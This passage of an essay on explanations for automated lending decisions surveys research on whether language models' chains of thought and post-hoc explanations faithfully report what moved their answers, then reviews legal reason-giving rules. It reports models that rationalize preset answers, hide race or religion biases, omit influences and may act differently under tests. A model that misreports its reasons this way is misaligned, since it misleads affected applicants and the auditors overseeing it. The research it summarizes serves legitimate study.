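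Fixed, published reference points would address a different problem, which is that a lender can change its reference point to suit a particular applicant. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* includes a checklist for reporting the settings behind an explanation, and Hinns and colleagues recommend standard procedures that others can reproduce. If A's lender had to register (5, 5) as its reference before seeing any applications, an auditor could repeat the calculation and would notice if the lender switched to (1, 10) for A. The auditor could confirm that the lender had followed its procedure, but not that the procedure was a good one. A lender could register a rule that it compares women only with women and then report truthfully that gender contributed nothing, although people would at least be able to see the rule and object to it.

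Auditors with access to the model can check an explanation most thoroughly. If they can run it on any file, they can test whether Steve's debts made a difference and whether a different gender would have. They still have to use realistic files, in case the model behaves differently when it detects a test. Running the model also doesn't show them its internal steps. With the code and weights, they could look for a hidden test detector or a separate branch for women. In a large neural network, though, the code alone explains little, and they would need experiments on its neurons like those of Hornischer and Leitgeb.

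Even this much access has limits. Bordt and colleagues warn that examining a system built by a large team takes a great deal of staff and money. Hinns and colleagues add that an auditor who has all the code a lender discloses still cannot tell whether the lender tried other explanations and discarded them. The lender might also hand over a model that it doesn't use. To check for this, the auditor could pick past applications at random, rerun them and compare the results with the decisions the lender sent. The auditor could then change the factor named in each letter by the stated amount and see whether the model approves the loan.

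## Whether language models report what moved their decisions

If a lender uses a language model instead of a scoring model, its chain of thought and any explanation it gives afterwards will read much like what a loan officer would say. Both are easy to produce, so the lender will be tempted to copy one of them into Steve's letter.

Whether an explanation comes before or after the answer doesn't show if it is faithful, though people may trust a chain of thought more because it comes first. A model may have already arrived at a refusal while processing Steve's file, in which case the reasoning it writes next doesn't affect the decision. An explanation that comes too late to affect the answer can still be faithful, as Lanham and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. If a loan officer refuses Steve as soon as she sees his debts and then writes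 a paragraph about them, she has described her reason correctly.

Whether a model's reasoning influences its answer is a separate question from whether the reasoning mentions other influences. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested both in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*. They added a cue to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, and looked at the cases in which a model switched to that answer. They also measured the probability the model gave its final answer after each step of its reasoning. In some models that had learned to reason by imitating a stronger model, the reasoning made the professor's answer more probable but never credited the professor. In models that had learned to reason through rewards, the professor's answer was usually probable from the start, and the reasoning barely changed its probability, even when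 it credited the professor.

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues found that models followed a pattern in the order of multiple-choice answers without ever mentioning it. The same year, Lanham and colleagues found that models' answers depended on their written reasoning much more in some tasks than in others.

### Answers that exist before the reasoning

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked inside models for answers already present before the reasoning began. They used five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families and four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a statement contained an anachronism, whether a conclusion followed from its premises, whether a social act was acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport was plausible. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:".

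When a model processes that final colon, each of its layers holds a long list of activations. For each task, the researchers took 500 questions and averaged the activations for those the model went on to answer "yes". They did the same for "no" and subtracted one average from the other:

w = μ(yes) − μ(no)

The result, w, is a direction in the space of possible activations. Each of 500 new questions then received a score for how closely the model's activations at the colon pointed in that direction. If these scores predict the model's answers, its activations contained information about the answer before it wrote any reasoning.

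The predictions were measured by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen question the model answered "yes" has a higher score than a randomly chosen one it answered "no". Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. For anachronisms and social acts, the AUC was at least 0.988 in every model. Results on the other two tasks varied more.

| Model | AUC, sport | AUC, logical deduction | Accuracy on logic without reasoning | Accuracy on logic with reasoning |
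|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.924 | 0.688 | 62.4% | 62.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.956 | 0.878 | 65.4% | 89.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.808 | 0.707 | 64.2% | 67.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.903 | 0.690 | 72.4% | 83.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.961 | 0.778 | 78.4% | 88.6% |

Logical deduction is the important exception. Reasoning made the three larger models 10 to 24 percentage points more accurate on it, so they must have worked out some of the answers while writing, and the activity at the colon predicted their answers less well. Reasoning barely helped the two smallest models. Their AUCs may instead have been low because they were often close to guessing.

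The researchers also replaced the reasoning with a row of dots. On logical deduction, no model changed more than a fifth of the correct answers the researchers sampled, so even on this task the models needed the reasoning for only a minority of the questions they got right. The models did not need reasoning to answer the questions about anachronisms, yet every model changed more than half its answers to them when the researchers substituted faulty reasoning.

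Cox and colleagues tested whether this activity also caused the answers by adding the direction w to the model's activations, or subtracting it, while the model was writing. One question asked whether a sentence in which the footballer Lionel Messi shot a free throw was plausible. Without the intervention, the model started from a true premise and correctly called the sentence implausible. When pushed towards "yes", it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and called the sentence plausible. In other cases the premises stayed true, but the answer no longer followed from them. Pushing along w changed more answers than pushes of the same size in random directions, which changed up to about half, the proportion that guessing on a yes-or-no question would produce.

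These invented premises resemble the reasons people gave for photographs they had not chosen. But the researchers forced the answers, so the experiment does not show how often models invent premises without interference. The intervention also continued while the model wrote its final answer, so part of its effect on that answer may have been direct. In a further test on a model trained to reason at length, Cox and colleagues could partly predict the answer but rarely managed to change it.

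### How often the reasoning changes to suit the answer

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for rationalization in models that nobody had tampered with. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions of the form "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", which always have opposite right answers, and asked 15 models each question ten times.

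The researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and correctly answered no. When they asked whether the Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and again answered no. In a larger sample, it answered no to the original question 198 times out of 200 and to the reversed one 126 times. Each argument looks reasonable alone, but no single standard supports both answers.

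The researchers counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if the model was much less accurate on one version and its errors fitted a general bias towards yes or no on questions of that type. The rate was 13.49 percent for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37 percent for DeepSeek R1, and 0.04 percent (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a low limit on reasoning length. They acknowledge that a change of wording may have led a model to recall different facts, in which case its reasoning could have produced the answer. As evidence against this, they found signs of the bias in the models' activations before the reasoning began.

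A rate of 0.04 percent is encouraging, but the test detects only reasoning that changes when the question is reversed. If a lender's model always marked down applicants from one district and its explanations always cited their debts instead, the test would miss these false explanations because they would be consistent.

A different test deletes parts of the reasoning. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, removed one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models and checked whether the answer changed. The share of sentences whose removal changed it is the necessity. They also gave the model each sentence alone, and the share that was enough to bring back the original answer is the sufficiency. Their overall score is

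necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

When judging whether film reviews were positive, OpenAI's o4-mini had a necessity of 88.3 percent and a sufficiency of 1.6 percent, which gives a score of 0.883 × (1 − 0.016) = 0.869. GPT-5.4 had a necessity of 0.1 percent and a score near zero. Across 486 medical questions, deleting any one sentence of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning changed its answer less than 2 percent of the time. Basu and Chakraborty call reasoning decorative when deleting a sentence rarely changes the answer and the model is about as accurate without the reasoning. They call it scaffolding in cases like Kimi-K2.5 on school mathematics, where reasoning raised accuracy from 2 to 96 percent but deleting a sentence changed only 1.4 percent of answers.

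They credit o4-mini's high score to training that rewards good reasoning, but such training does not guarantee a high score. Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that models trained this way changed their first answer only 24 percent of the time after reasoning, on questions where earlier work had found that reasoning helps little.

Necessity can also be low when the model did use the facts in its reasoning. Suppose Steve's heavy debts and his short time in his job are each enough for a refusal, and the model's reasoning has one sentence about each. Deleting either sentence would leave the refusal in place, so the reasoning would score zero for necessity even if the model had used both facts. One of the paper's experiments suggests that this happens. On reviews written with conflicting cues, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story, necessity rose to between 28 and 35 percent in three models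 whose reasoning had looked decorative. A high score shows that the written steps affect the answer, but not that they include everything that affected it.

### Asking the model afterwards

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested the explanations models give after answering. They inserted short pieces of reasoning into the chains of thought of three models, which reliably changed the answers across 45,000 samples. They then asked the models why their answers had changed, in 30,000 follow-up samples. When the inserted reasoning contained an extreme hint, more than 90 percent of the explanations omitted that reasoning and gave unrelated reasons instead.

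A model might be unable to tell an inserted thought from its own, but its explanations would still be unfaithful because they omitted the thought's content, which changed the answer. The researchers also found strong activity along directions they associate with flattery and deception. This suggests that the omissions follow a pattern, but it does not establish that a model intended to deceive.

A model's answer can also leave out influences that its reasoning acknowledges. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hints, including a professor's opinion and an answer hidden in the file's metadata. When a hint changed the answer, the chain of thought acknowledged the hint between 39.7 and 89.9 percent of the time, depending on the model. A keyword count found acknowledgements in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6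 percent of the answers. Keywords are a crude measure, and Young reports that three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates almost 13 points apart, but the gap between the reasoning and the answers is much larger. Steve would normally see only the answer.

### Leaving a factor out

Most of these tests count an explanation as unfaithful if it omits something that changed the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2026), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, think this confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A model's computation runs through a huge number of units at once, so any written account of it must leave something out. In some models, more than half of the chains of thought that had failed the hint test were faithful by other measures. When the researchers allowed the models more computation when answering, the share of hints mentioned in the text rose to as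 much as 90 percent in some settings. They also found that a hint can change the answer through the reasoning even when the reasoning never mentions the hint.

Their title is a reply to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, in which Barez, Wu and colleagues say that a faithful chain of thought must disclose all the relevant causes of the conclusion. But Barez and colleagues do not ask for a description of every internal step either, so the dispute is about which omissions matter.

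A refusal letter is a good test of whether a language model reports what moved its decision. Suppose a lender's model decides on Steve's file and on three altered copies of it.

| Debts | Style of the application | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy | Informal (Steve's file) | Refuse |
| Heavy | Formal | Approve |
| Light | Informal | Approve |
| Light | Formal | Approve |

If the letter says "your debts counted against you", it is true but incomplete. Steve can rely on it, because he will get the loan if he pays off his debts. Zaman and Srivastava's distinction fits this letter well. The distinction would not help if the model also refused applicants with light debts and an informal style. Debts would then have made no difference to Steve, and the letter would be false.

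But lenders usually list their reasons under the heading "the principal reasons for our decision were", which implies that the list leaves out nothing of similar importance. Steve's style was as important as his debts, since changing either would have reversed the decision, so the heading is false. The omission also harms Steve, because if he had known about it, he could have rewritten his application in an afternoon or complained that his style should not count.

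A chain of thought doesn't claim to list the main reasons for a decision, so one that leaves out a factor is often just incomplete, as Zaman and Srivastava say. The omission becomes a misstatement when a lender copies the text into a letter that claims to give the main reasons. If more computation would reveal the missing factor, the lender could have found it before sending the letter.

### Hiring and lending

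The factors in hint experiments are artificial, but models' explanations also omit factors that matter in decisions about people. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave language models real résumés and changed the names to suggest a different race or gender. Earlier studies had found that an instruction not to discriminate removed most bias. The instruction stopped working when Karvonen and Marks added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or a rule to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. Interview rates for otherwise identical candidates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates.

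The researchers searched the models' reasoning for keywords and had another model review it. None of the reasoning they examined mentioned race or gender. They also looked closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, which in one setting was 10 to 11 points more likely to interview Black and female candidates. Changing the name changed the decision on 63 résumés, and the reasoning did not mention race or gender for any of them.

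In models whose weights are public, the researchers found the directions in the activations that corresponded to race and gender, and held the activations at a neutral midpoint along them. This reduced the differences to less than 2.5 points. It worked even when a college, such as the historically Black Morehouse College, was the only clue to a candidate's race. The models' internal representation of race therefore contributed to the decisions. The researchers could not do this with Claude, so the evidence about Claude comes only from changing the names.

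Karvonen and Marks knew in advance which factors to look for. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had a language model suggest factors that might matter, then tested each one on seven models that decided on job applications, loans and university admissions. For each factor, they made two versions of every file and counted how often the decision changed in each direction. They reported a factor as unstated if it had a statistically significant effect and the model's reasoning cited it in at most 30 percent of the cases where the decision changed.

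Claude Sonnet 4 refused one loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. In its reasoning, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem for the refused application and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness for the approved one. Across 2,500 files, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It mentioned religion in its reasoning in only 12.4 percent of the cases where the decision changed.

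The reasoning given for that refusal mentions a real feature of the application but misstates how much it counted, so calling it incomplete is a poor defence. Someone who read that the debt ratio was insurmountable would expect the model to refuse anyone with the same finances, but it approved the other file.

Arcuschin and colleagues also found that two Gemma models favoured loan applications written in a formal tone and that one hiring model favoured candidates who spoke Spanish. They use "bias" for any systematic effect, fair or unfair, and warn that their edits to the files may sometimes have changed more than the intended factor. The effects were small, mostly between 2 and 6 points.

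Grok 4.1 Fast wrote about demographic factors much more than the other models. It mentioned one factor related to race in 67.5 percent of its responses, compared with 6 percent for GPT-4.1. But in loan decisions it sometimes mentioned an applicant's background only to call it "irrelevant to financial underwriting". The researchers counted such denials as mentions, so their test could not detect a model that used a factor while denying it.

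### Evidence that models can describe their own decisions

These experiments ask whether a model's text happens to mention an influence. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, asked models about their decisions directly, after arranging things so that common sense would not supply the answers. They invented 100 characters, each with a different kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for example, was buying a flat. Each option had five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and the researchers gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and +100. A character always chose the option with the higher total:

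total = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ + w₅a₅

Each a is the option's value for an attribute, and each w is that attribute's weight. Because the weights were random, Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 5,000 of these choices without showing them the weights. They then inferred the weights each model had learned from its new choices. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute. The correlation between the reported and the learned weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Without the training, the same models could only guess, and their correlations were 0.10 and −0.01.

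Next, the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. Accuracy also improved for choices the models had not been specially trained to make, from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o-mini. The highest correlation researchers have found for people describing their own weights is about 0.80.

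This is good evidence against the view that a model's account of itself can only be guesswork, but it concerns lasting preferences rather than particular decisions. A model might correctly write that it generally gives debts a lot of weight and still be wrong about why it refused Steve. Plunkett and colleagues also leave open whether the models introspect, that is, learn about their internal states from those states. The training that gave a model its preferences may also have taught it to describe them correctly.

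Researchers test whether language models can report on themselves by looking for self-knowledge that an outside observer could not have. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the results mixed. In one experiment by Felix Binder and colleagues, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour did. But when Siyuan Song and colleagues asked models whether sentences were grammatical, a model's answers matched its own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

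Other researchers change a model's internal state and check whether its reports change too. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey inserted the activity that represents a concept and asked the model whether it noticed anything. He found that models can report their states accurately, but do so inconsistently. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) kept the visible text the same while altering the hidden states, and found that this changed the models' reports. This is stronger evidence than accuracy alone, which often cannot establish introspection, according to *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026). But a model that notices an active concept may still not know whether the concept affected its decision. For example, it could correctly report that it had registered a person's religion without being able to tell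 whether religion made any difference.

### Explanations that help people predict a model

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested explanations by their usefulness for prediction, on 18 models including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A model decided a case, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its decision. Other models then predicted what it would decide in a similar case that differed in one or two features. They made one prediction without the explanation and one with it. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

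(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 70 percent of the time without an explanation and 79 percent with it, the explanation has removed 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, so the score is 30 percent. Across 7,000 pairs of cases, the models scored between 11 and 37 percent, so all 18 sets of explanations helped. But between 5 and 15 percent of explanations misled every predictor. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car drive on and kill four men when swerving would have killed four women, and explained that it was avoiding active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, which again killed the men.

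These results are compatible with the hiring and lending experiments. If a sentence about religion changes 4 decisions in 100, an explanation that leaves religion out can still predict the other 96. Explanations can therefore score well on average and still fail the few applicants who have the most reason to complain. Mayne and colleagues also warn that an average may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case.

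They also tested whether a model explains its own answers better than another model would, by replacing each explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. Self-explanations did better in all five families, but not by much.

| Model family | Score with self-explanations | Score with another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
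| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Mayne and colleagues take the difference as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. In four of the families, part of the difference may come from the model's access to its own chain of thought, but the Gemma models did not use one and still had a small advantage. Little of an explanation's value depends on that knowledge, since the outsiders' explanations in the table produced 88 to 95 percent as much improvement as the self-explanations. None of the studies in this section tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

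### A narrator who knows only the outcome

Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, proposes a standard centered on this comparison. The paper is about language models that explain *human* decisions, such as why someone turned down a gamble. It distinguishes predicting a choice, writing a plausible rationale for it, and explaining it. A system that does the first two well may seem to have done the third. Wang asks researchers to say exactly what their explanation is about and to compare it with weaker rivals, such as the account of a narrator who learns what the person chose and then writes reasons to fit. If the narrator's account does equally well in every test, the tests have not shown that the original account explains anything.

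The same standard applies to a model's account of its own decision. Steve's lender could give his file to an unrelated language model, tell it only that the answer was no, and ask it to write the refusal letter. The lender would then compare how well each letter predicts its decisions on altered copies of the file. The copies should include changes to Steve's religion and writing style, because the unrelated model would probably also mention his debts, and most changes to his finances would not show which letter predicts better.

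The lender's letter could still be true after a tie. If Steve's debts are enormous, any competent narrator will cite them, and they may well be the real reason. But the lender could not offer the letter as evidence of what its model did, because someone who knew nothing about the model could have written one just as good. For that evidence, the lender would have to rely on rerunning the altered files.

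Wang also suggests swapping the outcome. The lender could falsely tell its own model that Steve's loan was approved and ask it to explain why. If the model writes an equally confident letter about his steady income and good prospects, its explanations follow whatever outcome it is given, and the lender has little reason to trust its explanation of the refusal.

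## What accountability requires of the reasons given

How much an unfaithful refusal letter matters depends on what people need it for, and a letter that helps one person can be useless to another. Steve may want to challenge the refusal or plan his next application. A regulator may want to know whether the lender discriminates, and a developer may want to repair the model.

*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) discusses a secret and complex model that Washington DC introduced in 2009 to score its teachers. The city used the scores in deciding whom to fire. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher whose colleagues lost their jobs, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it couldn't explain. Vredenburgh thinks such teachers lose the ability to engage in "informed self-advocacy", which means having a say in the rules, following them to get what one wants, and holding decision-makers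 to account when they apply the rules wrongly. People need this ability most in institutions that have power over them and that they cannot realistically avoid.

Vredenburgh concludes that such institutions owe people two kinds of explanation. One states the rule and the main normative reasons for it. The other states the rule and what people generally have to do to satisfy it. Neither usually has to include the motivating reasons behind a particular decision. Vredenburgh requires more than a justification, because the explanation must state the rule in use, but less than Babic and Cohen wanted in 2023.

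### Contesting, correcting and planning

A justification can help people contest a rule. Vredenburgh describes Kyle Behm, who applied unsuccessfully for a series of low-skill jobs in 2012 and 2013. The employers used personality tests, and a friend told Behm that he had scored "red", the lowest result. He had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, saw possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants don't have a lawyer in the family, and someone who learns only that she was rejected because of her credit score may not see anything to object to. If the employer must also say that it treats credit scores as a sign of trustworthiness, she can reply that they are a poor sign of it.

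To contest how an institution applied a rule, people need to know more about what happened. Vredenburgh's example is an Australian program used to identify people who had been overpaid benefits. It spread their yearly income evenly over the year. Suppose a fruit picker earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and nothing for the other 13, when she claims benefits. The program divides her $26,000 by 26 and counts her as earning $1,000 a fortnight while claiming. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could correct their debts without learning anything else about their own cases.

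Vredenburgh uses this to show that accountability rarely requires the details of an individual decision. But the campaign worked because it described the program's actual method. If the government had said only that the program compared people's income with their benefits, which is a respectable policy, nobody would have found the mistake. A large neural network may have no single step like the averaging for campaigners to publicise.

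Steve has the same problem on a smaller scale. If the model refused him because someone entered the wrong start date for his job, a letter citing his debts will send him to check the wrong records. He may also accept every fact in his file but object to the reasoning. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) points out that people cannot answer an argument unless they know what led to the decision.

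A justification doesn't help developers correct a system, and they can sometimes manage without an explanation too. Buijsman mentions Tesla's driving software, which mistook the full moon for an amber traffic light and slowed cars down on the motorway. Anyone can guess the cause from the moon's colour and shape. Subtler mistakes are harder to diagnose from a list of errors. Even a correct diagnosis may not lead to a precise repair, because developers can often do little except retrain the model on different data.

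Planning depends much more on faithfulness. In *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, Vaassen (2022) argues that even reliable opaque systems can undermine people's autonomy by hiding from them how they could affect the result. Vredenburgh would tell people what generally causes the outcome that a rule is meant to reward, such as loan repayment. This discourages them from chasing a proxy, as a university would if it opened a student gym to climb a ranking without making its students better off. However, Steve could become a much safer borrower in ways that the lender's model doesn't register, and it would refuse him again. Vredenburgh therefore adds that people need to know the relevant rule.

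An accurate statement of what would have changed the decision may be all Steve needs to plan, but such advice can leave people dependent on whoever gives it. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk imagines a child protection program that tells parents how to keep their child, which might mean turning up on time for appointments, giving up alcohol or moving house. The stakes are so high that the parents would have to obey, even though they could not ask why moving house would help. Each parent who complied would also make the program's predictions more accurate, which would make it harder to argue for changing the program. This is a good reason not to let advice replace the means of contesting a decision, but a weaker objection to giving the advice, since the parents would be no freer without it.

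### Discrimination, blame and respect

People can detect discrimination without any explanation. Vredenburgh notes that US employment law relies on statistical patterns because motives are hard to see in a single case. The federal equal employment agency compares each group's hiring rate with that of the most successful group, and treats a ratio below 80 percent as a warning. If an employer hires 30 of every 100 male applicants and 21 of every 100 female applicants, the ratio is 70 percent, and the employer may have to justify its procedure. The employer gives this justification after the disparity is detected. If it could satisfy everyone with a justification at the start, it would never have to produce the hiring figures.

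Assigning blame requires information about the people responsible, and even a perfectly faithful letter would not expose the managers who chose a model in order to avoid lending in Steve's part of town. Pamuk adds that advice about what to change tends to put the responsibility on the applicant, because it implies that something about him caused the refusal. Pamuk wants governments instead to justify the whole system in terms the public can understand, so that people can see who chose to distribute its benefits and burdens that way. This would help to assign blame only if officials stated their real aims.

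It is harder to say what respect requires. In *What we owe to decision-subjects*, Behrends, Basl and Grant (2023) argue that people who make decisions about others owe them duties of consideration, and that automated systems sometimes lead decision-makers to violate these duties. The duties concern both what decision-makers believe about a person and how they decide what to do. On the evidential side, the paper discusses accuracy, ignoring available evidence, and using morally inadmissible evidence.

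Suppose Steve encloses a letter from his employer confirming that his job is permanent, and nobody at the lender reads it because the model has no field for it. The lender has failed to consider available evidence. Even a faithful explanation wouldn't correct that failure, though it would at least show him that nobody had read the letter.

*The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) identifies four purposes of the legal duty to give reasons. The duty improves decisions, helps people to challenge them, respects the people on both sides as agents, and strengthens the decision-maker's authority. Decisions improve because an official who knows she will have to write down her reasons takes more care. *Lost in Translation* (2023), by the same researchers, adds that a model is under no such pressure. The researchers conclude that explanation programs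 mostly fail at the first three purposes and do very well at the fourth. This means that explanations can lead people to trust an institution that has done nothing to deserve it.

Their argument is too strong where an explanation gives Steve the fact he needs to win a challenge, and the pressure can affect a lender's staff even if it can't affect its model. But the argument explains why it matters whether an institution looks for its reasons before or after it decides. An officer who has to find a ground before she refuses Steve may discover that she doesn't have one, but nobody will discover this if a program supplies the ground after the refusal.

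| Task | Is a justification enough? | Is a faithful explanation necessary? | Is a sincere institution necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contesting a decision | Only for challenging the rule itself | Yes, for challenging how the institution applied the rule | Not if the person can get the records |
| Correcting the system | No | Often, though patterns of error can be enough | No, but someone has to want to repair it |
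| Planning what to do next | No | Yes, about the changes the person could make | Yes, if the advice has to hold for the next application |
| Detecting discrimination | No | No, if auditors have results or can rerun cases | Not if auditors have independent access |
| Assigning blame | No | Yes, to establish what the system did | No, but its real motives must come out somehow |
| Showing respect | Yes, if someone believed and weighed it before deciding | Not in full, but a false one is disrespectful | Yes |

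### Reasons that come too late

Courts distinguished an institution's actual grounds for a decision from those it gave later long before institutions used models to make decisions. The U.S. rule comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). The managers of a utility holding company bought preferred shares in it while the commission was considering plans to reorganise it. The commission agreed that they had acted honestly and paid a fair price, but refused to let them convert the shares into stock in the new company because it thought the courts' principles about trustees forbade such purchases.

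The Supreme Court found that those principles did no such thing. The commission's lawyers then offered a better argument, based on its long experience of how managers control a reorganisation. The Court refused to consider whether this would have justified the order, because the commission had not relied on it. By contrast, judges will uphold a correct result that a trial judge reached for the wrong reason. Stack (2007), in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, adds that the Court regularly upholds laws on grounds that Congress never stated. Courts treat agencies more strictly because Congress gave the judgment to the agency, and a court that supplied its own grounds would be taking over the decision.

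The commission reconsidered the case and reached the same result with a different rationale, and in 1947 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the decision. The rule was more than a formality because it forced the people with authority over the decision to consider the new ground and adopt it as their own, even though the managers gained only a four-year delay. If an agency ran LIME only after someone sued, it would be in the position of the commission's lawyers. If its staff ran LIME beforehand, examined the result and decided on that basis, they could meet the *Chenery* rule, which concerns the agency's ground for its decision, not the basis of the model's output. The agency would still lose if that ground didn't support the decision.

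An agency can also give a reason at the right time without having acted on it. In *Department of Commerce v. New York*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2019) reviewed the Secretary of Commerce's decision to add a citizenship question to the census. The Secretary said that the Department of Justice had asked for the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. More than 12,000 pages of internal papers showed that he had wanted the question from about his first week in office. His policy director did not know why, but thought it was his own job to "find the best rationale". Commerce officials approached two other offices before the Secretary persuaded the Department of Justice to make the request.

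The Court found the Secretary's decision reasonable and reasonably explained, but a narrow majority still sent it back because his only stated reason "seems to have been contrived". The Court wrote that agencies must offer genuine justifications that courts and the public can scrutinise. Justice Thomas objected that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate rationale. He feared that opponents of any policy would now accuse officials of pretext.

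The majority tried to keep the exception narrow. Judges normally look only at the agency's explanation and its records, and they investigate motives only after a strong showing of bad faith. An agency is also allowed to have unstated reasons alongside its stated ones. An official who lets a score settle a case and then asks a language model to justify the result does much the same as the policy director did. A court could reject even a good explanation if the records showed this, but in most cases nobody would see the records.

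English courts generally let officials use later evidence to clarify the reasons they gave for a decision, but not to change them fundamentally. In *R v Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov* (1996), a council refused to house a family that had left its home in Greece, saying it was not satisfied that relatives had harassed them there. When the family sued, an official swore that he had accepted their account but thought they could reasonably have stayed. The Court of Appeal would not let the council replace its original reason with this one.

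Judges distrust late reasons partly because people's memories adapt to what they need to prove. A stored model does not have this problem, so an expert could rerun the original file a year later and show accurately what the score depended on. Under *Ermakov*, the council might use this evidence to clarify a letter that had already named the right factor. If the letter had named a different factor, the evidence would show that the letter was false, and the family should win.

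### Credit refusals and European rules

US credit law is more specific. Regulation B requires lenders to give the factors they actually considered or scored, so a justification alone cannot satisfy it. A LIME explanation can, if it lists those factors. In a 2022 circular about complex algorithms, the CFPB noted that post hoc methods only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to check the approximation, which may be impossible with less interpretable models. It also said that lenders must give reasons however complex their model is. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, but the duty to give reasons comes from the statute and the regulation and does not depend on the bureau's circulars.

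The same test applies to a language model's explanation for refusing a loan, and the lender would have to rerun the model on altered applications to show that the explanation passes.

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. As Taylor notes, it was controversial whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice largely settled the point in February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because she could not understand them. But telling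 her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which weighs the company's interest against the customer's.

A post hoc explanation could meet part of this standard. A correct statement that more income would have changed the result is the kind of information the court had in mind, and a program can find it by running the model. A rationale that merely fits the refusal would fail, because it does not describe principles that anyone applied. Earlier guidance on the GDPR told companies to find simple ways of giving people the criteria they relied on. *Automated decisions based on profiling*, in the trade journal SCL, had similarly observed that a company can do this only if it knows what the criteria were.

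Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that organisations base on certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. Anyone seriously affected by such a decision may ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. LIME doesn't describe the system's role, and neither would a language model's account of Steve's debts. To understand that role, Steve would need to know whether an employee could overrule the score and whether she ever did, which only the lender can tell him.

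The Act, as adopted in 2024, made Article 86 apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main duties on high-risk systems, in some cases until December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, but it depends on the rules that define a high-risk system. Postponing those rules would make it unclear when people could use the right it grants.

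### Officials who let a program give the reasons

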